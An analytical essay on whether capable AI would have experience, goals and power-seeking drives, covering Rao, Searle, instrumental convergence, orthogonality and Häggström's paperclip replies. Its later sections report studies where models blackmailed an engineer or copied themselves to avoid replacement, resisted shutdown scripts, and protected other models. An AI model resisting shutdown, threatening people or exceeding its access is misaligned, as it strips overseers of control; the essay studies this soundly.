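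The premise about text is doubtful. A boiler repair manual lists draining the tank before opening the valve because the job works in that order. A program that learns to predict the manual has to learn some of that order. People can test whether it learns enough to guide a repair, and dismissing the idea as incoherent would settle the question before anyone had tested it.

Rao's standard for robots is also looser than his standard for text. He suggests that there is something it is like to be a robot if, at the very least, a person could inhabit its body, for instance through a virtual-reality headset wired to its sensors. Nagel's example of imagining oneself with webbed arms was meant to rule out this move, and Rao insists earlier in his essay that the question is what it is like for the bat. A person wearing a headset connected to a crane's cameras learns only what it is like for a person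 to look out from a crane.

He also does not require a physical body for experience. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. Its environment was only a Go board, but its moves had consequences there and it learned from them. If that is enough for experience, the requirement is feedback from a structured environment, which software can provide.

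Six months later, in *Text is All You Need*, Rao (2023) gave text a larger role. He was responding to Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine whose moody replies had unsettled users. He concluded that text is enough for "personhood", by which he means whatever makes people treat something as a person, without irony, and feel that it treats them as persons in return. He thought text could not supply doubt, the awareness that one's words may fail to match the world, and he still called for embodiment in the fullest kind of AI. Doubt is a more practical requirement than experience, because a system that never noticed its mistakes would be bad at getting things done, and an observer could find this out without settling whether it feels anything.

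### The salamander

To be generous to his opponents, Rao grants, though he doesn't believe it, that a computer could have experience by carrying out the right computations. He arbitrarily draws the line for having experience at animals about as complex as a salamander. He then imagines engineers replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. The result is robot A. The engineers also build robot B, which has a silicon brain of the same design but was never a salamander. Rao calls this the Salamander of Theseus, after the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank.

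Perhaps the engineers have slowly killed the salamander and made two zombies, the philosophers' term for things that behave as if they had experience but have none. Perhaps both robots have experience. Or perhaps only A has it, because something was inherited from the animal or emerged during the replacement. Rao finds none of these answers satisfactory or obviously true. If experience disappeared along the way, somebody would have to explain what was lost when each circuit did the work of the neuron it replaced. If only A had it, the way the two brains function could not explain why, because they function alike. He ends up open to the possibility that computers can have experience.

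The story proves something only to those who accept its starting assumption. For them, it makes the question of machine experience coherent and removes one reason to think that silicon rules it out. Rao also uses it to show that experience has little to do with how intelligent a creature is, since salamanders are not very intelligent. But the salamander gives us no reason to think that great intelligence requires experience, so that claim would need a separate argument.

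The story doesn't support the idea that experience changes what a creature does, because it depends on the robots behaving alike. Whichever answer is correct, A and B snap at the same fly, and if salamanders were large and dangerous, the two robots would be equally dangerous.

### Searle on malice

The philosopher John Searle connected consciousness to danger more directly in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. In Searle's famous Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside receive sensible replies, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

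In the review, Searle applies the same reasoning to motives. He argues that a machine would need a real motive to set out to destroy people, and that computers have no real motives because they are not conscious. In his view, talk of a computer's beliefs and desires only describes how its designers made it behave. He makes a similar point about information in a later letter to The New York Review of Books, arguing that books, computers and temperature gauges contain it only in a form that depends on conscious minds. He therefore dismisses the prospect of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

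One could reject the claim that computers have no consciousness. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion that Forumite opened in 2022, one participant objects that Searle compares a human mind with a spell-checker and generalises from the difference to every possible program. But even if Searle is right about consciousness, his argument gives little reason to think people are safe from machines. He easily imagines a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Those robots would kill people even though they had no motives in his sense.

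Searle can reply that in this case the danger comes from the programmer. He then needs the further claim that a machine without real motives will not do serious harm that nobody intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, gives a counterexample in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million. The code efficiently did something its programmers had not meant it to do, without any malice toward the firm.

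The position Searle attacks also differs from the one in Bostrom's book. MIRI points out that Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and that Searle never mentions the passage. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, replying to similar criticism from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wrote that his main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A system could have this ability if it reliably picked actions that scored well by the standard its designers gave it. Trouble would come if that standard left out something people care about.

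### Harm without an inner life

Searle denies that Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a life-size board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that crushes whatever it lands on. Someone trapped there would care how good Deep Blue's moves were, not whether it counted as a chess player.

Nobody thinks that a virus has an inner life, and evolution by natural selection, which produces new viruses, has none either. Yet both have killed very large numbers of people, so a thing can be dangerous without having experiences. Rao does not deny this, since he accepts that bridges and chemicals can be dangerous too. He could say that a virus is another ordinary hazard, one that doctors fight with vaccines and quarantine. But the naive argument concerns a machine that would plan ways around the quarantine,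 which a virus does not do.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment of the outcome pump comes closer to that. The pump is an imaginary device that resets time repeatedly until a chosen outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning house sets it to get the mother far away from the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, and the pump stops because she is now far from the building. The device searches through possible outcomes and finds one that its user would have done anything to prevent, although it has no feelings, malice or thoughts.

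The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who thought that search could be dangerous without experience cited the pump and added a version without time travel. Suppose engineers with unlimited computing power simulated the effects of every possible design for an industrial robot, then built whichever came closest to a target. The chosen design would be extremely good at reaching the target, including at persuading people to build it. The commenter admits that nobody has that much computing power, and that a real system would need intelligence, in the sense of search measured in bits, to narrow the possibilities. The example shows that the idea of dangerous search without experience is coherent, but not whether engineers can build a sufficiently efficient search without also creating experience.

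The most general reply is that machines that behave identically in similar circumstances do the same harm, whether or not they have experience. If two copies of a program control the water supplies of two similar towns, and both shut the same valve, both towns go without water even if only one copy has experience. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same reasoning in a passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom*. He proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, and observes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

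This reply succeeds against Rao's argument about words. If he reserves "intelligence" for things with experience, we can call the other machine's ability something else, and the machine will still shut the valve. The reply is weaker against someone who denies that there could be two such machines. On that view, experience contributes to what a machine can do, so a machine without it could not do everything the other can. Describing the two as identical except for experience assumes that this view is wrong.

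### If a machine needs a body

Steven Byrnes, the LessWrong reader who suspected that Rao had something like this in mind, argued that a machine could be dangerous even if it needed a robot body to understand what is going on, solve problems creatively and change its plans when they fail. People know how to put AI into robots, and he expects that they would eventually build such a machine that way if there were no other. He asked Rao whether people would then be safe because nobody would ever build it, because it would not want to crush humanity, or because it could not, and he rejected all three answers.

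His reply treats the need for a body as an engineering requirement rather than an objection. Rao's own essay gives grounds for this, because its last part describes how somebody might build a machine with worldlike experience, although he gives the attempt almost no chance of success. When Rao answered Byrnes, he relied mainly on how reality limits what computation can achieve, which is a claim about power, not experience.

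The need for a body would still affect forecasts. Robots are expensive, they break, and they cannot repeat a task a million times in an afternoon. If machines could learn to act only through a body, progress might be slower and easier to watch than progress in software. Byrnes notes, though, that a virtual body in a simulated world might serve as well as a physical one. Engineers can copy a simulation and run it fast, which would remove most of the delay.

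### Testing the claim on working systems

The remaining part of Rao's argument is the causal claim that a system without experience, or without a body, cannot act competently for long. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that training on internet data could not fuel "super" agent-like behaviour of any sort. Since then, developers have connected language models to software tools and set them to work on long tasks.

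METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks how long those tasks can be. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to a model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released seven months after Rao's essay, had a horizon of three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later figures are about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least sixteen hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

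A five-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours, however long the model itself takes. METR found in March 2026 that its January figures for recent models were up to 20% too high. It considers anything above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows little more than that its horizon is long. The tasks also take place on a computer and usually have a result that somebody can check, so they don't measure whether a model could nurse a patient or mend a roof.

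Even if we discount it heavily, the rise from minutes to hours is evidence against the claim that competent action requires a physical body. A model usually cannot complete a programming job that takes a person five hours by reciting a memorised answer. It has to inspect files, form a plan, run the program, see that it fails and try something else. When it acts on evidence that its first idea was wrong, it shows a working form of the doubt that Rao found missing in chatbots.

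A defender of Rao could reasonably reply that developers did not make these systems from internet text alone. After the first stage of training, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment, such as a folder of faulty code, by typing commands and receiving responses, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good score. This is much more like AlphaGo Zero playing against itself than like reading. The defender could count it as a way of being situated, which would mean that Rao was right that text is not enough and that developers supplied what was missing.

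The evidence doesn't exclude this, because METR's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from acting and how much from larger models, better text or better tools. But the answer makes Rao's position much less reassuring. One reason he gave for treating superintelligent language models as nonsense was the need for a worldlike environment. If a terminal and a set of failing tests can provide one, companies are already building the kind of system that he said might, with enough further development, pose a coherent alignment problem. If they can't, then systems that are neither situated nor embodied can do hours of skilled work. The defender can still say that work in the physical world is different, and METR's tasks don't test that.

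### Whether the machines feel anything

METR's results cannot settle whether competent action requires experience, because nobody knows whether the systems it tested have any. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues checked AI systems against indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no system was conscious then, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that would meet the indicators. A year later, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious AI systems in the near future. The 2023 study assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Searle denies this, so meeting the indicators would not persuade him that a system was conscious.

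Whether these systems have an inner life matters a great deal for how people ought to treat them. MIRI compares them to bears. Learning that bears are conscious might change what we owe them, but it would not obviously change the advice to hikers. The comparison is slightly oversimplified, since knowing that an animal feels pain can help someone predict what it will avoid. With a machine, however, developers can observe what it avoids without first deciding whether it feels pain.

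If Rao's supporters are right that nothing can plan and act well without experience, then a machine that does both has an inner life, but it is no less dangerous for that. If they are wrong, a machine could be just as capable without one. Someone deciding whether to give such a machine control of a water supply needs to know what it can do and what it tends to do, and can investigate both without settling whether it has an inner life.

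## Goals and agency: whether intelligence brings wants

A machine's abilities limit what it could do, but what it tends to do also depends on whether it has goals and what they are. The naive argument assumes that a very intelligent machine would want things, and want them enough to push people aside. Many capable machines want nothing in any useful sense of the word, so a defender of the argument has to explain what would give a capable machine goals.

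### From a thermostat to a person

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. It takes one measurement and has two possible responses. If somebody leaves a window open in January, it runs the heating all night, because nothing in it represents windows.

A chess program works out what might follow each move and chooses the move with the best prospects, so when its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. But it does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, even when it is about to win, because it considers only chess positions.

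A planner that answers questions compares possible futures in the wider world. If its owner asks how to heat a house more cheaply, it may recommend shutting the window and insulating the loft. Its advice could be better than any engineer's, but the planner stops once it has answered, even if the owner ignores the advice.

An agent carries out a plan, checks the result and tries something else if the result is wrong. If the plan is to open a window and the window sticks, the agent looks for a tool or calls a carpenter. It keeps working toward the outcome despite obstacles, which may include a person who wants to switch it off.

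A person usually has several motives at once. A caretaker wants to keep the house warm but would not burn the furniture to do it, because he also wants to be honest and to keep his job. He can decide that a goal is not worth pursuing. He also feels the cold, though a machine could pursue goals without feeling anything.

Intelligence alone does not give a system goals. A rat is an agent by this standard, while a planner that knew more than every engineer alive would still be a planner. Developers can turn a planner into an agent with fairly little engineering, and without making it more intelligent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes the usual method. A user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and reports the results so that the model can revise the plan.

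### Thermostats and gods

Rao objects that people stretch the word "intention" to cover everything from thermostats to godlike intelligences with inscrutable aims. His objection depends on whether the word can mean the same thing in both cases. In his view, nobody has shown that a godlike intelligence would have more of the same thing a thermostat has a little of.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a single meaning of "goal" that the argument could use throughout. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work from the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we assume that the thing has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given them.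 People take this third stance when they play against a chess computer. They can't trace its circuits during a game, but they can assume that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that a system has goals if assuming so reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

By this test, a thermostat barely has a goal. We can predict everything it does from its wiring diagram, and saying what it "wants" makes that hardly any easier. Knowing what an agent wants helps much more. Someone who knows that a hospital robot is trying to get a blood sample to the third floor can predict that it will take the ramp when the lift breaks down, without knowing anything about its software. Dennett thought the difference was one of degree, with no point between a thermostat and a person at which real goals begin. So people can use "intention" in the same sense for a thermostat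 and an advanced agent, without equivocating.

The test supports Rao about the god, however. We can't predict anything from a goal that nobody can specify, so crediting a superintelligence with inscrutable intentions gives no reason to expect either harm or safety. Even a definite goal may fit the machine's behaviour only in the circumstances in which people have watched it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. During training, assuming that it wanted to open chests would have led to much the same predictions as assuming that it wanted to collect keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

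### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

If intelligence can go with almost any goal, nobody can infer a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence. A believer could instead look for behaviour that almost any goal would produce. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro took this approach in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals (those pursued for their own sake) have reason to adopt the same instrumental goals (those pursued because they help with another goal). Self-preservation is one example because, as Russell puts it and Tarsney repeats, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation and the preservation of one's goals, and Bostrom's list also includes technology and resources.

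Suppose a painting robot stands in a white room and its owner asks it to shut down. If it shuts down, the room stays white. If it stays on, it can paint the room red, blue or green. We know only that each of the four colours is equally likely to be the one it wants the room to end up. The robot will shut down if it wants white and stay on if it wants any other colour, so there is a three in four chance that its goal favours staying on.

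With *n* colours of paint, the share of goals that favour staying on is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a robot with 99 colours would have a 99% chance of staying on. None of these goals includes survival. A robot that likes red stays on because it can't paint when it is off.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As Thorstad explains, they start with any assignment of rewards to the states a system could reach, then shuffle the rewards among those states in every possible way. If one action leaves open a wider set of futures than another, it is best in at least as many shuffles. A permanent shutdown leaves open only one state, so avoiding it tends to be the better choice across the shuffles.

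### What the count takes for granted

The example assumes that the robot's goal is random and that the robot pursues it reliably, foresees the outcomes, cares only about the colour, and faces no penalty for disobeying. The result also depends on the robot having a further choice if it stays on. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and shows that in a single choice between two acts, such goals are as likely to favour one act as the other. If the robot had only red paint, the chance that it stays on would fall to one in two.

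Gallow confirms that an agent with random goals is more likely to favour acts that leave it more choices later. He also finds biases toward acts with more predictable results and toward keeping the agent's present desires. He finds no general bias toward survival. In his example, a player chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death and returns survivors to the same choice. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so a player with random goals is more likely to favour it. Plans for gaining power are numerous, which raises the chance that one of them is best, but their results are harder to predict, which lowers that chance. In an online reply to critics, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these biases would be stronger.

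Thorstad objects to the counting. Suppose that the robot, instead of shutting down, can enter what he calls Dreamland, a set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, there are now twelve final outcomes, and three in four possible goals favour going there. If defenders of the count accept this, developers have an easy way to make machines safe. If they reply that a sensible machine would see these states as much the same, they can no longer predict what it will do by counting states.

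The second answer is surely right, so the argument can no longer rely on the three-in-four figure. But the robot that likes red still has the same reason to stay on. How often machines will have such a reason depends on the goals people actually give them, and most paid work, from painting a room to running an advertising campaign, requires a machine to stay on until it has finished.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals tell us much about a real machine. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one, because he did not get his values at random. A trained machine doesn't get its values at random either. Still, the agent that collected keys shows that training can produce a goal the developers did not intend. The machine has a reason to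 stay on if it needs to be running to achieve that goal, even if the goal isn't hostile. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Real agents also have more than one goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that a person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the resources in the world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the familiar scenarios assume one overriding goal, which evolved creatures do not have. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He concludes that the argument for catastrophe has to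 show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, not just that power is useful.

Having many goals does not by itself make a machine safe, because staying switched on might help with nearly all of them. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because some of his goals restrain him, and a machine would need goals that do the same. Time pressure can also restrain an agent. Gallow notes that if an agent's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the delivery.

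Tarsney defends a core of the thesis but also shows where it makes no prediction. Suppose the final colour of the room depends partly on chance, and the painting robot can have one of two devices. The first lets it rule out one of the four colours, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one colour to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. A robot that is content with anything except green prefers the first device, because it is then certain to be satisfied, while the second gives it a chance of only 5/6. A robot that likes only red prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. If the robot's goal is random, we can't predict which device it will prefer until we know whether most goals are easy or hard to satisfy.

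Another dispute is whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it does not. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader replied that developers will plausibly build machines whose present goals determine how they judge the whole future, because people are roughly like that. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis. It fairly concludes from such disputes that the safety concern remains, but that the critics have changed what its supporters need to show by experiment.

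### Whether today's models try to survive

A 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine says, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire," and checks two well-known stories against their transcripts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 hired a person through Taskrabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied that it had poor eyesight. The transcript shows that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had supplied an account, a false name and a credit card. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI, told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. Testers at Apollo Research had told that chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had given it a company email explaining that it was being shut down because the company no longer had that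 aim.

Hinton told the writer that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The transcript fits this claim better than the essay suggests. In it, the chatbot shows no wish to survive for survival's sake, but it does act against its replacement after people give it a goal it could not achieve if replaced.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic looked for such behaviour in a wider range of models, sixteen in all, from several developers. The models worked in invented companies, where they had harmless business goals, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from emails that someone at the company plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and in another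 scenario some helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4 "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" in a similar test, a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post on *Agentic Misalignment*.

These results weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. Adapting an example from Russell, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But Anthropic found harmful behaviour in models that would normally refuse harmful requests, so a model's answer about what it would do is poor evidence of what it does during a task. However, Anthropic wrote the emails so that the model learned about the threat and the means of blackmail together. The results don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone outside a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time,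 though that was a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

A small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had a different outcome. It consisted of 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, using four models and two ways of prompting them to reason. Every model refused the espionage. No run ended in blackmail, although some reached the length limit while the model was still explaining its refusal. Newer models may behave better, or they may have learned to recognise scenarios that were already public. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

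The most informative evidence about survival comes from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to keep answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with the shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

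Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined the same set-up. It analysed the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the model was told explicitly that complying with the shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished when models were told that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had wanted to survive, this news should have made them resist more.

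The DeepMind result is therefore evidence against a built-in survival drive in these models, but not against instrumental convergence. A model that blocks a shutdown because it still has maths problems to solve is doing what Russell's coffee-fetching robot would do. Its resistance comes from the task, and people can remove it by making clear that the shutdown matters more. This is reassuring if they remember to do so and the model obeys. The experiment did not test a model with a trained-in goal that instructions could not override. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions about danger from one study of one harmless task, and the same caution applies to conclusions about safety.

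Some models also act to protect other models, according to a University of California study that Fortune (2026) reported in April. Instrumental convergence does not explain this well, because saving another model does not obviously help a model finish its own task. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this behavior from human data, since people protect those they care about. They also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

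"Solidarity" is the kind of word that worries Christopher Summerfield and colleagues in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied on striking anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They urge AI researchers to use proper controls and avoid mental terms that the evidence does not support. In its own summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic says that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". A plainer account would give the instructions, the emails and the share of runs that ended in a threat.

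The shutdown experiment shows why the advice is useful, but also that mental terms can be helpful. "It is trying to finish the task" correctly predicted what would happen when the instructions changed, while "it wants to survive" did not, so the first description is better by Dennett's test. We can't tell from either description how much harm a model could do. Mitchell, who thinks the survival instinct is an illusion, warns that a model with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

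### Capable machines without goals

Gallow asks in passing why a superintelligence could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building such a system. One part of their "Scientist AI" develops theories to explain data, another uses the theories to answer questions, and both account for their uncertainty. Its developers would train it to understand the world rather than change it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to check agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

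If this works, developers can build highly intelligent systems that have no goals, and proponents of the naive argument can't assume that intelligence brings goals with it. But a buyer could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in a loop like the one Tarsney describes, repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answers automatically. Many buyers would have a reason to do this, because they want finished work more than advice. Tarsney expects people to choose to build agents, since machines that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour. Using a Scientist AI to check agents also makes sense only if there will be agents to check.

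Commercial demand is much weaker for a machine that cares about itself. Cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tells Quanta Magazine that to care about its survival, a machine would need a body that could fail and that it had to maintain by its own activity. It would then put its own existence before any task. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to risk going to Mars.

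The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live and tricking people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell them to. That exception is large, because people give agents a goal and leave them to deal with the obstacles. Although few customers would pay for a machine that put its own safety first, many would pay for one that keeps going until it has finished the job. Such a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, unless its developers have made obeying the off switch more important than the job.

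## Whether "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises

One might hope that a machine clever enough to outwit its owners would also be clever enough to see that its job was not worth harming them for. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this hope into an objection. They argue that people who expect a catastrophe use "intelligence" in one sense when they describe how powerful the machine will be, and in another when they say that it could want anything. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

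1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk, one that could end the human species.

The authors call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named after the axes of a graph, where a point can have any height at any horizontal position. The word "would" makes the singularity claim stronger than most people who worry about AI need it to be. When a reader pointed this out online, the authors confirmed that they meant a machine definitely out of control, but conceded that the argument might not require this.

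### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably. The singularity claim relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence by comparing it with people in nearly all areas. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters in it, which Müller and Cannon describe as widening the frame. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win after deciding that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

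The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Legg and Hutter's formula measures something of this kind. A route planner, for example, finds the quickest way to the airport without assessing whether the trip is a good idea.

If a word changes its meaning between two true premises, a false conclusion can follow. Banks lend money, and a heron is standing on the bank, but the heron is not standing on something that lends money. Müller and Cannon find the same fault in the argument that intelligent machines are dangerous. A machine with general intelligence would escape control, and a machine with instrumental intelligence could have any goal (the orthogonality thesis), but it does not follow that both are true of the same machine. Treating instrumental intelligence as a part of general intelligence doesn't fix the argument, because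 the thesis would then hold only for that part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might lead it to revise its goals.

A defender can use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon think this makes one of the premises false. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and sometimes act on the revision. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing. A machine far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same, so we would need a new argument for believing that it could keep any goal, no matter what it was.

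Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go better than any person, and they threaten nobody, because they model only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account how electricity, money and people's behaviour affect whether it wins. According to Müller and Cannon, a machine that can widen its frame that far is generally intelligent, which brings back the first problem.

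Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary descendant of the Go program. In the story defenders tell, it can realise that it won't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't realise that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to say the machine can have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

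One of their examples suggests a less arbitrary line. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general has not revised her final goal. However much of the battlefield she considers, she still judges everything on it by whether it helps her win. Asking whether her side deserves to win would be a different kind of thinking, and she could be a brilliant general without it.

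### The paperclip maximiser

The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. A superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible eventually turns everything into paperclips, including the people who built it.

Long before that, people would object. Suppose a town council is voting on whether to cut off the factory's electricity. To win the vote, the machine has to know what the residents fear, whom they trust, and which promises would reassure them. It might have to understand their moral views better than they do. But it can use this knowledge without sharing their fears or values, just as a chess player can use her opponent's desire to protect his queen to capture it.

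*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) explains why the machine's understanding might leave its goal unchanged. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, though he is unsure how often it would. Suppose it considers giving up paperclips to protect ecosystems. While it is deciding, it still judges both goals by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

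Häggström also describes a case where the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser and reads its source code. If the maximiser adopts the same goal, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

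He answers the AlphaGo+++ example by distinguishing between considering a thought and concluding it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, including that killing everyone is bad. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligence would make it less likely to agree. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will correctly deny that killing everyone is bad when doing so leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "reduces pleasure or increases suffering", it may well agree and carry on anyway, because it cares only about Go.

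In the online discussion, the authors maintained their reading of the orthogonality thesis, that the machine cannot consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that, under the thesis, an agent might have such thoughts without being moved by them, which is closer to Bostrom's wording. Another argued that people revise only their intermediate goals, never their final ones. The authors conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and wondered whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything. They also said they could be read as assuming that the results of reflection are not random. That assumption is not enough to support their objection, because a machine could reflect in an orderly way and still settle on a terrible goal.

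Häggström's reply has a weakness too. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true of the imaginary machine by definition, so we can't infer from it whether engineers will ever train a machine with such an unbending goal. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible.

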